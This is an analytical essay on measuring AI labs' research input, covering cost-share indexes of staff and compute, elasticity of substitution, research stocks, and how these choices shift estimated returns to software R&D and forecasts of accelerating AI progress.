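Suppose pay per researcher at the same lab rises by 10% during the year, while the price of a computation falls by 30%. The lab then spends $660 million on staff and $1.47 billion on compute. Its total spending grew 2.13-fold, a rate of 0.76, while prices, weighted by cost shares, fell at a rate of 0.22. Adding the fall in prices to the growth in spending gives research input growth of 0.76 + 0.22 = 0.98, as before.

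This method needs a price index for AI research, and no existing index fits. Dividing the lab's spending by a wage index would give 1.9-fold growth in research input, while dividing by an index of compute prices would give 3.0-fold growth. The correct index has to combine the two, weighting each by its share of the lab's own costs.

There is also no public series of total research spending for a frontier lab. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that labs publish their annual spending and a price index they construct themselves. A lab could do this without revealing how many researchers or chips it has.

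### OpenAI from 2022 to 2025

Ho and Whitfill calculated the index for OpenAI over the years following the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. They put compute growth at 1.30 (3.7-fold a year), staff growth at 0.85 (2.3-fold) and compute's cost share at 0.67:

g_I = 0.67 × 1.30 + 0.33 × 0.85 = 1.15

OpenAI's research input therefore grew about 3.2-fold a year. The share is the midpoint of a range from 0.59 to 0.75. The low end gives index growth of 1.12 and the high end 1.19, so the choice of share has little effect on the result. Raising the share by ten percentage points adds only 0.045 to index growth, which is a tenth of the difference between the growth rates of labor and compute.

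If staff and compute grow at the same rate, their cost shares don't affect the growth rate of the index. Cunningham and colleagues don't know the cost shares, but they assume that staff and experiment compute both triple each year, so a weighted average of the two growth rates gives an index that also triples each year.

Errors in the growth rates can change the index more. Ho and Whitfill took the compute growth rate of 1.30 from OpenAI's annual spending on compute, not the quantity it used. If each dollar bought 30% more computation every year, the quantity grew at 1.56 and the index at 1.33 instead of 1.15. The labor growth rate of 0.85 comes from total staff, including people who do no research. If the number of researchers grew at only 0.50, the index's growth rate would fall from 1.15 to 1.04.

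Compute's share matters a lot for predicting the effect of adding labor without adding compute. Doubling labor alone raises research input by 33% if compute's share is 0.59, but by only 19% if it is 0.75.

### How much of OpenAI's research spending goes to compute

The low estimate of 0.59 is compute's share of OpenAI's reported 2024 spending of $1 billion on research compute and $700 million on salaries. To get 0.75, Ho and Whitfill counted only research staff, added the value of those employees' shares and used a broader definition of research spending.

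The $1 billion is almost certainly too low, because it is amortized and leaves out training compute. With the same salaries and Epoch AI's estimate of $5 billion for all R&D compute, compute's share is 0.88.

The table shows how the share depends on what one includes. The rows with share awards use Whitfill and Wu's assumption that salary is 40% of total pay, which turns $700 million of salaries into $1.75 billion. The last row also assumes that half of this pay goes to research staff.

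| Compute | Pay | Compute's cost share | Index growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research compute as reported, $1 billion | Salaries, $700 million | 0.59 | 1.12 |
| Research compute before amortization, $2 billion | Salaries, $700 million | 0.74 | 1.18 |
| All R&D compute, $5 billion | Salaries, $700 million | 0.88 | 1.25 |
| R&D compute without final runs, $4.5 billion | Salaries, $700 million | 0.87 | 1.24 |
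| R&D compute without final runs, $4.5 billion | Salaries and shares, $1.75 billion | 0.72 | 1.17 |
| R&D compute without final runs, $4.5 billion | Research staff only, $875 million | 0.84 | 1.23 |

The last two rows suit the index best, because final training runs test few new ideas and share awards are a cost of hiring researchers. Based on these rows, compute's share in 2024 seems to have been somewhat above 0.67, perhaps 0.7 to 0.85. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by Cottier and colleagues that researchers' pay makes up about a third of the cost of training a model, which would put compute's share at two thirds at most.

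Dollars are a better unit than computations for cost shares, because the lab also has to pay for the idle chips that Denain and Wu describe. The finding that about 90% of OpenAI's R&D compute spending went to experiments does not give a cost share, because it leaves out staff pay.

### Whether labs buy research at the lowest cost

Cost shares are the right weights only if labs have chosen a sensible mix of staff and compute. One commenter on an online version of Whitfill and Wu's study doubted that labs have done so. The commenter guessed that Anthropic would get 1.5 times as much research from twice as many researchers, but only 1.18 times as much from twice as many chips. These guesses make labor's elasticity about 2.5 times that of compute. But the commenter estimated that Anthropic spent only 0.28 times as much on pay as on research compute, so cost shares would give labor, relative to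 compute, about a ninth of the weight that the guesses imply.

If the commenter is right, cost shares give compute far too much weight. Rescaled to sum to one, the guessed elasticities are 0.71 for labor and 0.29 for compute, whereas the spending ratio gives 0.22 and 0.78. With OpenAI's growth rates, the index would grow at 0.98 using the elasticity weights, instead of 1.20.

The size of the gap is uncertain because it depends on a guess about productivity and a rough estimate of spending. With OpenAI's reported spending of $700 million on labor and $1 billion on R&D compute, the ratio of labor to compute spending is 0.7 and the gap shrinks to a factor of 3.6. With the same labor spending and $5 billion of R&D compute, the gap grows to a factor of about 18.

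A lab might reasonably not hire more researchers even if each one would add a lot, because new researchers need managers and months of help from colleagues. Their full cost can therefore be well above their pay, in which case salaries' share of spending would understate labor's weight. Labs may also buy chips partly to serve future customers, or to have them ready when AI can do more of the research.

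Long contracts make it harder to adjust the mix of labor and compute. According to Sacra's company profile *Anthropic*, Anthropic has about $895 billion of purchase commitments and leases, of which $69.8 billion is due in the year after September 30, 2026. Its compute spending that year will therefore depend heavily on what it expected when it signed those contracts.

The price of the last unit can also differ from the average price. Anthropic paid extra for short-term compute in 2026, which suggests that an additional unit of compute was worth more to it than the average price of its chips. If so, the cost share understates compute's weight.

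Cunningham and colleagues argue that cost shares remain informative even if labs don't minimize costs, because the shares reflect what a lab believes about the value of each input. Labs know more about their own research than outsiders do. But if they all overestimate the value of compute, averaging cost shares across labs won't remove the error.

### Shares that change over time

Ho and Whitfill apply one compute share to the whole period, but their growth rates imply that the share changed. Compute spending grew at a log rate of 1.30 per year and staff at 0.85. For compute's share to stay constant, pay per employee would have had to rise by 57% every year.

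If pay per employee stayed the same and compute's share was 0.67 in 2024, then its share was 0.45 in 2022 and rose to 0.76 by 2025. The usual way to handle a changing share is to calculate growth separately for each year, using the average of the shares at the start and end of that year as the weight. This lowers average index growth from 1.15 to 1.13, so assuming a constant share makes little difference here.

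Compute's share can also fall. If OpenAI's total pay was $1.75 billion in 2024 and grew in line with staff, at 2.3-fold a year, and if R&D compute spending matched the $9 billion projection for 2025 that Epoch AI reports, compute's share fell from 0.74 in 2024 to 0.69 in 2025. It may well have risen again in 2026, when OpenAI committed to roughly triple its compute budget.

Yearly shares are best for measuring the past, but forecasting also requires predicting how the shares will change. Those changes depend on how easily researchers and compute can replace each other.

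### How substitution changes the result

Researchers can sometimes save compute by thinking harder about which experiment to run, and a lab with plenty of chips can test ideas without first working out which are promising. But at some point, more thinking doesn't help without a test. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input replaces the other. If researchers' pay rises by 1% relative to the price of compute, a cost-minimizing lab raises its compute per researcher by σ percent.

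Economists often use a function in which σ is constant:

I = [a · E^ρ + (1 − a) · L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

E is experiment compute and L is labor, both measured relative to a starting year, and a is compute's cost share in that year. The value of σ determines what happens when compute gets cheaper:

- If σ is above 1, labs switch to compute so readily that its share of spending rises.
- If σ is exactly 1, the function becomes E^a · L^(1−a), known as Cobb–Douglas, and shares stay constant.
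- If σ is below 1, labs can't switch easily and compute's share falls.
- If σ is 0, research needs the two in fixed proportions, and more of one is useless without more of the other.

The table starts with a compute share of 0.67. In one column, both inputs grow for five years at the rates Ho and Whitfill found for OpenAI, and in the other, labor increases tenfold while compute stays fixed.

| σ | Average index growth when both inputs grow | Research input after a tenfold rise in labor alone |
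|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 1.21 | 3.2-fold |
| 1 | 1.15 | 2.1-fold |
| 0.83 | 1.13 | 1.9-fold |
| 0 | 0.85 | Unchanged |

When labor and compute both grow quickly, σ barely affects the index unless σ is close to zero. The value of σ matters much more when only one input grows, for example if AI systems suddenly supplied a lot of labor to a lab with a fixed number of chips.

A σ below 1 also puts a ceiling on what labor can achieve by itself. Davidson's essay *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* considers ρ = −0.2 (the σ of 0.83 in the table), at which an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would speed up software progress about 30-fold. Setting L to infinity in the formula gives the ceiling, a^(1/ρ). This is 0.5^(−5) = 32 with equal weights but only 7.4 with a compute share of 0.67, so the ceiling depends heavily on both the share and σ.

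### Whitfill and Wu's two estimates

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from the choices of their four labs. They had 27 observations, each covering one lab in one year, although the periods they list for the four labs add up to only 25. They regressed compute per employee on the ratio of pay to the price of compute, allowing each lab its own constant level of productivity. If labs minimize costs, the slope is σ.

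With raw compute as the input, they found σ = 2.58, which implies that researchers and compute are easy to substitute for each other. They then replaced raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a lab could run, by adding the compute for final training runs to the regression. That gave σ = −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that the two inputs must be used in fixed proportions.

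The estimates conflict because the price of a computation fell over this period while the price of a near-frontier experiment rose. For example, if a computation becomes ten times cheaper but an experiment near the frontier needs 100 times as many computations, the experiment costs ten times as much as before. Compute's share of the labs' spending rose as the share going to pay fell. One would expect this with σ above 1 if the input is compute, which became cheaper, but with σ below 1 if the input is experiments, which became more expensive.

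Whitfill and Wu repeated the regressions with different samples and methods.

| Version | σ with raw compute | σ with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| Only 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages used to correct for reverse causation | 2.77 | 0.13 |

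They describe the results as qualitatively similar throughout, but the estimate of 0.89 is an exception. Its standard error is about 0.1, so the true value could easily be above or below 1. This exception shows how much the raw-compute estimate depends on the measured price. If compute really became cheaper faster than rental prices fell, for example because better algorithms let researchers run the same test with fewer operations, then the labs responded less to each percentage point of the price change, and σ is lower. The estimate for 2020 onwards is also too imprecise to rule out a σ of 1.

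The near-frontier estimate has a more basic problem. Under the one-third assumption about research compute, a regression that holds training compute fixed also holds research compute fixed, so only headcount can vary. The estimate of −0.10 therefore shows only that, for a given amount of training compute, labs did not employ fewer people when pay was high relative to the price of compute. This is weak evidence about whether experiments can replace researchers. The assumption also keeps each lab's number of near-frontier experiments constant, so if researchers and experiments were needed in fixed proportions, the labs' rapid hiring would have been pointless.

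Whitfill and Wu see one reason to doubt the raw-compute version. If it were correct, adding training compute to the regression shouldn't have changed σ, but it changed σ completely. This test is weaker than it looks, because the quantity they are trying to explain includes research compute, which they calculated from training compute. They list other limitations, including the small number of firms, unreliable data and the assumption that all researchers are equally good, so neither estimate is a sound basis for choosing σ.

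### What the two estimates would mean for the index

If raw compute is the right input and σ is 2.58, the cost-share index works well as long as researchers update the shares. Compute's share rises as compute gets cheaper, so the index's growth rate gradually approaches that of compute. An outdated share would give too little weight to compute, the faster-growing input.

If near-frontier experiments are the right input, the growth rate of their number is OpenAI's compute growth of 1.30 a year minus the growth of training compute, about 1.50, or −0.20. Even with a σ of 1 and the usual cost shares, index growth would drop from 1.15 to 0.14. With fixed proportions, research input would shrink as fast as the number of experiments, by 18% a year. This is hard to believe for a period of fast software progress, which suggests that researchers learned a lot from experiments well below the frontier.

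In the more plausible intermediate case, the size of a useful experiment rises with the square root of final-run compute. The number of useful experiments then grew at 1.30 − 0.75 = 0.55, and the index at 0.65, little more than half of Ho and Whitfill's figure. Cunningham and colleagues also list as an open question whether research needs larger experiments as training runs grow. The answer affects the index far more than any plausible error in the cost share would.

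### The lower weight from R&D industry accounts

Douglas and Verstyuk give computing power a weight of 0.20, less than a third of Ho and Whitfill's 0.67. They apply the same theory of cost shares to 2017 US industry statistics. Research and development organizations spent about 80% of their value added on employee pay, which leaves 20% for capital. The same calculation for the whole US economy gives capital a weight of 0.45.

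With a weight of 0.20, OpenAI's research input would have grown at 0.20 × 1.30 + 0.80 × 0.85 = 0.94. That weight is probably too low for a frontier lab, because the industry includes many organizations that spend most of their money on scientists and comparatively little on computers, and because the 2017 figures predate the largest increases in spending on AI chips.

Value added excludes whatever an organization buys from other companies. OpenAI rented nearly all of its computing power in 2024, so its cloud bill would not appear in value added. The method could therefore give compute a weight close to zero at a lab that spends most of its budget on it.

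The weight of 0.20 may be more suitable for the broad field that Douglas and Verstyuk study, using data that start in 1970. For most of the time since then, a typical AI researcher probably cost much more than the computers they used. Douglas and Verstyuk took the weight from theory and industry data rather than fitting it to the history of AI, and their model still tracks papers and patents reasonably well over several decades.

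### Surveys and randomized budgets

The cheapest way to check the weights is to ask the people who divide a lab's budget. Cunningham and colleagues propose asking research managers how much more progress they would make in three cases:

- twice as many researchers and the same compute;
- twice as much compute and the same researchers;
- twice as much of both.

Suppose a manager's answers are 1.2, 1.3 and 1.8 times as much progress. The base-2 logarithms of the first two give elasticities of 0.26 for labor and 0.38 for compute, so compute's weight is 0.38 / (0.26 + 0.38) = 0.59. This weight doesn't depend on what the lab spends, so comparing it with compute's cost share would show whether cost shares are misleading.

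The answer for doubling both also shows whether σ is above or below 1. If σ were 1, doubling both would multiply progress by 1.2 × 1.3 = 1.56. The manager expects 1.8, which is more than the separate gains would give, so σ is below 1. An answer below 1.56 would put σ above 1. The commenter who made guesses about Anthropic in effect answered the questions about doubling one input, but without an answer for doubling both, those guesses can't be used to estimate σ.

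Managers may not know the answers, and those who want more chips have a reason to exaggerate how much chips would help. Managers may also answer with the next few months in mind, when a team can't change its methods much. Over several years, researchers with little compute can learn to design experiments that use less of it, so short-term answers would probably understate σ.

Experiments would be more convincing. A lab could randomly give some teams extra researchers, others extra compute, and others both, then compare how much training compute their discoveries save. Ho and Whitfill suggest randomizing researchers' compute budgets, and Whitfill and Wu plan randomized trials to estimate σ. Ho and Whitfill also want to test how well improvements found in small training runs work in large ones, which would help decide whether to measure the input as raw compute or as near-frontier experiments.

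Such trials are expensive, because a lab would have to give some teams a mix of staff and chips that it thinks is wrong. Cunningham and colleagues suggest varying AI labor instead of human labor, since a lab can change a team's budget for agents overnight, without hiring or moving anyone. But the result would apply to people only if agents and researchers depend on compute in the same way. Agents may need more compute if they run many more experiments than people do.

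Teams also share what they learn. If a team with extra chips finds a better training method, the comparison teams will want to use it too, and the measured benefit of the extra chips will shrink. Keeping discoveries secret between teams would prevent this, but few labs would accept the delay. The number of teams is another limit, because useful discoveries are rare and vary in value. In a lab with 20 teams, most of the measured progress could easily come from one team, regardless of that team's budget.

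## Adding up past research and choosing a starting value

A lab's software depends on earlier research as well as this year's, but an index of labor and compute covers one year at a time. Some estimates of returns therefore compare software efficiency with the research stock, the total of all past research input. To calculate the stock, researchers must choose a starting value for the research that already existed when the data begin. With five years of data, this choice can easily change the estimated returns by a factor of three.

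### Why some estimates use cumulative research

In *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025), Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill argue that the level of technology depends on all the effort that has gone into a problem so far, so doubling a field's workforce doesn't immediately double its level of technology. They therefore define r by doublings of cumulative input, as Epoch AI does. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses the same definition for software and counts all earlier work in the field.

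*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* instead describes returns as the change in efficiency when the number of researchers doubles. The two definitions agree in the long run, because a lab that has twice as many researchers every year ends up with twice the stock. They can differ a lot in the short run. Suppose a lab has 500 researchers and a stock of 1,000 researcher-years. After another year, its stock is 1,500 if staffing stays the same, or 2,000 if it doubles its staff at the start of the year. Doubling the staff makes the stock only a third larger than it would have been, so with r = 1, efficiency is also only a third higher.

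A stock is most useful when research input grows unevenly. If a lab's headcount stays constant while its software improves, the shortcut r = g_A / g_I gives an infinite r, but the stock still grows and so gives a finite one. A stock also works better when input jumps suddenly, as with OpenAI's use of AI agents in 2026, because the jump barely changes the stock at first.

The evidence that efficiency follows cumulative research is mostly indirect. Forethought points to experience curves, in which a product's cost falls by a steady percentage each time cumulative production doubles, as has happened for decades with transistors and solar panels. But experience curves are based on units produced, and economists often attribute the falling costs to workers and companies learning by doing. Research spending on transistors and solar panels also grew exponentially, so cumulative and yearly spending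 grew at similar rates, and we can't tell from these cases which of the two matters. Forethought considers its formulation more plausible than the main alternatives, but lists it among the assumptions that could overturn its analysis if wrong.

### Integrating the Jones law

The Jones law itself implies a research stock. It takes three steps to find it:

1. Multiplying both sides of the law by A^β gives A^(β−1) · dA/dt = θ · I^λ.
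2. The left side equals the rate of change of A^β, divided by β. Therefore d(A^β)/dt = βθ · I^λ.
3. Adding this up from a first date t₁ to a later date t₂ gives

A(t₂)^β − A(t₁)^β = βθ ∫ I^λ dt

The integral on the right covers only the research between the two dates. If efficiency at t₁ was negligible, the second term on the left can be dropped, and A^β is proportional to the integral. With λ = 1, the integral is the sum of yearly research inputs. Doubling this sum doubles A^β, which multiplies A by 2^(1/β). Since r = 1/β when λ = 1, each doubling of the sum gives r doublings of efficiency.

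Efficiency is rarely negligible when the data begin. Suppose it triples every year for five years and β = 0.37. A^β then rises 7.6-fold, so the starting term is still 13% of the final one. To keep A^β proportional to the stock, one has to add a starting stock of

S(t₁) = A(t₁)^β / (βθ)

The starting stock should represent the amount of research it would have taken to reach the starting efficiency from nothing. The researcher can't use the formula to calculate it, because the formula depends on β and θ, which the researcher is trying to find.

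### The perpetual inventory method

Economists who study ordinary research and development (R&D) have the same problem, and usually solve it with the perpetual inventory method. Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025), in *The Rising Returns to R&D*, use it to build research stocks for American manufacturing companies from 1976 to 2018. Each year's stock follows from the one before:

K(next year) = I + (1 − δ) · K

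K is the stock at the start of the year, I is the year's research input, and δ (delta) is the depreciation rate, the share of the old stock that loses its value during the year.

The equation also gives a starting stock if one assumes that research had been growing at a steady yearly rate g before the data begin. The stock then grows at g too, so next year's stock is (1 + g) · K. Substituting this into the equation gives I = (g + δ) · K, and therefore

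starting stock = first-year input / (g + δ)

Here g is the ordinary percentage growth rate, because the stock changes once a year. For input that grows by 50% a year, g is 0.5 instead of the continuous rate of 0.41.

### A worked example

Suppose a lab's research input is 100 units in the first year and grows by 50% a year, while its software efficiency triples every year. Over five years, efficiency doubles 5 × log₂(3) = 7.92 times. With no depreciation, the formula gives a starting stock of 100 / 0.5 = 200. Adding up the earlier years directly (66.7 + 44.4 + 29.6 + ...) gives the same figure. The table also shows the results for starting stocks of 100 and 1,000.

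| | Input | Stock, starting at 100 | Stock, starting at 200 | Stock, starting at 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 100 | 200 | 1,000 |
| End of year 1 | 100 | 200 | 300 | 1,100 |
| End of year 2 | 150 | 350 | 450 | 1,250 |
| End of year 3 | 225 | 575 | 675 | 1,475 |
| End of year 4 | 337.5 | 912.5 | 1,012.5 | 1,812.5 |
| End of year 5 | 506.25 | 1,418.75 | 1,518.75 | 2,318.75 |
| Doublings of the stock | – | 3.83 | 2.92 | 1.21 |
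| r (7.92 / doublings) | – | 2.07 | 2.71 | 6.5 |

The lab's research and software are the same in all three columns. With a starting stock of 200, the stock grows by exactly 50% a year, and r equals the ratio of growth rates, 1.10 / 0.41 = 2.71. A smaller starting stock doubles more times over the same five years, so each doubling appears to achieve less, while a larger one doubles fewer times and makes research look more productive.

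Assuming a λ of 0.5 would change the calculation but not the result for steady growth. The stock would then be the sum of the square roots of the yearly inputs, which grow by only 22% a year. The starting stock would be worth 4.5 years of first-year input instead of 2, and the stock would double 1.46 times in five years. Dividing 7.92 by 1.46 gives 1/β = 5.4, and multiplying by λ gives an r of 2.71 again. But early years would count for more, so an error in them would affect the result more.

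### The starting stock in Forethought's estimates

Forethought illustrates its definition with a toy model in which AI systems write research papers that make them more efficient. In one version, the first doubling of efficiency takes 2 papers, the second takes 3, and each later one takes 1.5 times as many as the last. For r to stay fixed, the stock of papers must grow 1.5-fold with each doubling of efficiency. The stock must therefore start at 4 papers and grow to 6, 9 and 13.5, which gives r = 1 / log₂(1.5) = 1.71.

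Ignoring the 4 earlier papers would make r appear to be 0.76, because the stock would grow 2.5-fold, from 2 papers after the first doubling to 5 after the second. An r below 1 means that progress slows in this model, but here it is speeding up, since the first doubling takes two months and the second takes one and a half.

Neither Forethought nor Davidson and colleagues choose a starting stock for real data. They rely mainly on Epoch AI's estimates for computer vision and other software, which use the number of researchers each year. Forethought explains that dividing the doubling time of research by the doubling time of efficiency gives a rough r, and a technical note by Davidson and colleagues likewise treats r as a ratio of exponential growth rates. So the definition of r uses cumulative research, but the estimates use yearly flows. The two match only if the stock grew as fast as the flow,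 which amounts to choosing the starting stock from the formula.

This assumption is quite strong for computer vision. The number of authors in Erdil and colleagues' data grew by 89% a year from 2012 to 2022, so the formula gives a starting stock of 1 / 0.89, or about 1.1 years of research at the 2012 level. If relevant research had instead grown by only 8% a year before 2012, the starting stock would be 12.5 years of research at that level. The stock would then double 5.7 times over the next decade instead of 9.2, and r would be 2.3 instead of 1.45. The truth is probably between these two cases, because much of the older vision research dealt with hand-designed methods that neural networks replaced.

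### What depreciation could mean for ideas

Ando and colleagues try depreciation rates from 10% to 30% a year, since nobody has measured the true rate well. They prefer the word "obsolescence" because a company's research loses value when a rival releases something better, not by wearing out as a machine does. In their example, VisiCalc, a spreadsheet program introduced in 1979, had more than 18 rivals before Lotus took over its market in 1983.

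They also infer that obsolescence has become faster. Companies should invest in research until its return just covers their costs, which include interest, the after-tax price of research, and obsolescence. The estimated return has doubled since the 1970s, while interest rates and the after-tax price of research have fallen, so obsolescence is the main remaining cost that could explain the increase.

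These rates describe what research is worth to the company that paid for it, not what it adds to software efficiency. VisiCalc lost its customers, but programmers still knew how to write a spreadsheet, and Lotus could build on the idea. The Jones law contains no depreciation. If we added 30% depreciation to the worked example, efficiency would fall by 62% if everyone stopped research for a year, since 0.7^2.71 = 0.38. That makes little sense when A measures the compute needed for a fixed level of performance, because last year's code would still run.

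Depreciation makes more sense for research whose value depends on scale. Some methods help small models but do nothing for large ones. Years of work on recurrent networks, an older design for language models, lost most of their use when the Transformer replaced that design. Code written for one type of chip may be useless on the next, and a lab can lose track of why an old experiment failed when the people who ran it leave. If A follows the newest and largest models, a rate above zero is reasonable. Nobody has measured that rate for AI, and there is no particular reason to expect it to match the 10–30% that economists use for manufacturing.

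When research grows steadily, the depreciation rate doesn't affect r as long as the starting stock comes from the same formula. With 30% depreciation, the starting stock in the example falls from 200 to 100 / 0.8 = 125, but it still grows by 50% a year, and r is still 2.71. Ando and colleagues similarly find in their data that when research grows at a roughly constant rate, the response of output to research is about the same whether they use the stock or the previous spending flow.

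A starting stock that doesn't match the depreciation rate causes problems. Combining the old starting stock of 200 with 30% depreciation raises r to 3.5. A starting stock of 1,000 shrinks at first, ends the five years only 10% higher than it began, and gives an absurd r of about 60.

### When AI research began

Counting all research since the field began avoids assuming a past growth rate, but AI has several possible starting dates. The workshop that gave the field its name took place in 1956. Neural networks became the main method for image recognition after 2012, and Google researchers introduced the Transformer in 2017. The choice among these dates matters much more if early research grew slowly.

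Suppose the data in the worked example begin in 2020. The table shows the total research from each date until then, assuming that input grew by either 50% or 10% a year to reach 100 units in 2020.

| Counting starts in | Starting stock, 50% earlier growth | r | Starting stock, 10% earlier growth | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1956 | 200 | 2.71 | 998 | 6.5 |
| 2012 | 192 | 2.66 | 533 | 4.4 |
| 2017 | 141 | 2.35 | 249 | 3.0 |

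With 50% growth, the 56 years before 2012 add only 8 units, so it hardly matters whether the count starts in 1956 or 2012. With 10% growth, those years make up nearly half of the stock. Broad counts of AI research usually grow slowly, so combining a broad definition with an early start date can produce a very large starting stock.

Choosing a start date also means judging which ideas matter. Starting in 2017 gives no weight to research before the Transformer, even though the Transformer uses residual connections from computer vision. If the count starts in 1956, a year spent on hand-written rules for translation gets the same weight as a year spent on language models. Depreciation, which would reduce the weight of old work gradually, seems more reasonable than excluding everything before a cutoff date.

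A lab's founding is usually the worst starting date for a study of a single company, though it is the most tempting. A new lab has no research of its own, but its first models can be nearly as efficient as anyone else's because its staff bring their experience and can read what others have published. So the starting efficiency in the integrated Jones law is substantial, and the starting stock can't be zero.

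The choice of starting value can change the estimate of r for Anthropic about threefold. Its staff worked about 170 staff-years in 2023, 560 in 2024 and 1,590 in 2025. If it grew steadily from its founding in 2021 to 85 employees at the start of 2023, it had built up roughly 85 staff-years by then. The total then rose from 85 to 2,405, or 4.8 doublings in three years. If efficiency tripled each year, it doubled 4.75 times over the same period, and r is 0.99. But if the ideas Anthropic started with had taken another 1,000 staff-years at other companies and universities, the total doubled only 1.65 times, and r is 2.9.

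The second figure isn't necessarily better than the first, because the starting stock and the yearly inputs have to cover the same people's research. If the stock includes other people's research, the yearly inputs should also include whatever Anthropic learned from others after 2022, and that would lower r again.

### Why short series are most exposed

The starting value's influence fades as new research accumulates, and fades faster when research grows quickly. The table extends the worked example, with research growing by 50% a year and efficiency tripling throughout.

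| Length of the series | r, starting at 100 | r, starting at 200 | r, starting at 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 2.07 | 2.71 | 6.5 |
| 10 years | 2.32 | 2.71 | 4.4 |
| 20 years | 2.50 | 2.71 | 3.4 |

The starting value still makes a noticeable difference after 20 years, and few data series for AI are that long. The reinforcement learning data from Erdil and colleagues cover four years, and most headcount data for the newer labs begin in 2023. Erdil and colleagues note that the Jones law may need an initial period of convergence before steady growth in research produces steady growth in efficiency. A short series from a new field may fall entirely within this period.

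To reduce the effect of the starting value, one can build up the stock from the first year but compare it with efficiency only from the end of the second year onward, when the starting value makes up less of the total. In the five-year example, this narrows the range for r from 2.07–6.5 to 2.35–5.3. But it leaves only three years of efficiency data, so errors in measuring A could matter more than the starting value did.

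### Reporting the sensitivity

A study that uses a research stock should report its yearly inputs along with the total, so that readers can try other starting values. Stating the past growth rate that the starting stock implies also helps. Without depreciation, this rate is the first-year input divided by the starting stock. In the worked example, a starting stock of 1,000 implies that research had been growing by 10% a year, a stock of 200 implies 50%, and a stock of 100 implies that it had been doubling every year. Readers may find it easier to judge whether 10% growth is believable for that field than whether 1,000 units is too much.

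The study can then report r for its preferred growth rate and for the lowest and highest rates that seem plausible. It should report this range separately from the statistical error, because more precise data on the same five years wouldn't narrow the range.

If efficiency data exist for every year, they can also be used to check the starting stock. If the stock is correct and r is constant, every year should give the same r. In the example, a starting stock of 200 gives 2.71 every year. Starting at 100 makes r rise from 1.58 in the first year to 2.49 in the fifth, and starting at 1,000 makes it fall from 11.5 to 4.5. A steady rise would therefore suggest that the starting stock is too small, and a steady fall that it is too large. For AI software, however, measured efficiency usually varies so much from year to year that only the largest drifts would be visible. When input has grown steadily,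 the plain ratio of growth rates is therefore the better choice, since it gives the same r as the formula's starting stock and makes the assumption of steady growth easier to see.

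## How the choice of input changes the estimated returns

When research grows steadily, the returns to research, r, are the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research input, and the starting stock doesn't affect the result. The choice of input can still change whether r is above or below 1.

### One rate of progress, six values of r

The table divides the same rate of progress, a tripling of efficiency every year (a continuous rate of 1.10), by six growth rates from earlier sections.

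| Research input | Growth rate (g_I) | Yearly multiple | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| All AI papers, worldwide | 0.08 | 1.1 | 14 |
| Index of OpenAI staff and near-frontier experiments, with the number of experiments constant | 0.28 | 1.3 | 3.9 |
| DeepMind staff | 0.34 | 1.4 | 3.3 |
| OpenAI staff | 0.85 | 2.3 | 1.29 |
| Index of OpenAI staff and compute, weighted by cost shares | 1.15 | 3.2 | 0.96 |
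| OpenAI compute | 1.30 | 3.7 | 0.85 |

These values are illustrations based on published growth rates, not estimates of any lab's returns. The tripling describes language models in general, and OpenAI and DeepMind may each have improved faster or slower. The inputs are also imperfect. For example, if each dollar of OpenAI's compute spending bought 30% more computation every year, the r for compute would be 0.70.

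Even without the paper count, which is far too broad for frontier models, r runs from 0.85 to 3.9 for the same software.

Staff and compute together produced the progress, but the rows for staff or compute alone are calculated as if one input produced all of it. The estimate of 1.29 therefore doesn't mean that doubling OpenAI's staff alone would have doubled efficiency 1.29 times.

The two index rows count both inputs but differ in the unit for compute. The 0.96 estimate measures compute by spending. The 3.9 estimate measures it by the number of near-frontier experiments, which are close in size to the lab's largest training runs, and assumes that the lab could afford the same number every year. Staff, with a weight of 0.33, is then the only input that grows, so the index grows at 0.33 × 0.85 = 0.28.

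### Matching the threshold to the input

The threshold of r = 1 comes from a thought experiment in which AI labor on a fixed stock of chips is the only research input. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* acknowledges that this assumption overstates the case for acceleration if progress also needs experiments that take nearly as much compute even when software improves.

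If the input includes experiment compute, the threshold has to change. Suppose AI systems take over all the labor, which has a weight of 0.33, while experiment compute stays fixed:

1. Efficiency doubles, so the same chips run twice as many AI researchers.
2. Research input rises only 1.26-fold (2^0.33), because experiment compute hasn't changed.
3. That is a third of a doubling, so it eventually yields 0.33 × r doublings of efficiency.
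4. Progress accelerates only if 0.33 × r is above 1, which requires an r of more than 3.

Progress accelerates if r is above 3, or equivalently if r times labor's weight is above 1, and fades if it is below. Multiplying by labor's weight turns the 0.96 into 0.32 and the 3.9 into 1.29. Both estimates assume the same software, staff and spending, so the unit used for compute determines whether the estimate implies that progress fades or accelerates.

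The 1.29 equals the figure for OpenAI staff alone because labor's weight cancels out. If the number of experiments was constant, all the growth in research input came from staff, and dividing by headcount gives the right answer for labor.

With OpenAI's staff growth and a labor weight of 0.33, labor's returns fall below 1 once the number of useful experiments grows by more than about 13% a year. Raw compute grew 3.7-fold a year, so returns could have stayed at 1 or above only if larger experiments had used up nearly all of that growth.

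Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) makes a good objection to treating experiments as fixed. Better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs. If researchers could train a model of GPT-3's size on a laptop, each of them could run experiments at that scale. AI would then increase both labor and experiments, and the threshold for r would be 1 again.

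But efficiency gains must have had the same effect in the past. If they count as extra experiments, the number of experiments at a fixed level of performance grew at 2.40 a year (1.30 + 1.10), not 1.30. The index then grew at 1.89, and r is 0.58. Someone who counted the extra experiments in the forecast but not in the history would compare an r of 0.96 with 1 and conclude that progress could almost sustain itself.

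| Unit for experiments | Growth of experiments | r | Share of research input that rises with AI | Result to compare with 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments at a fixed level of performance | 2.40 | 0.58 | All | 0.58 |
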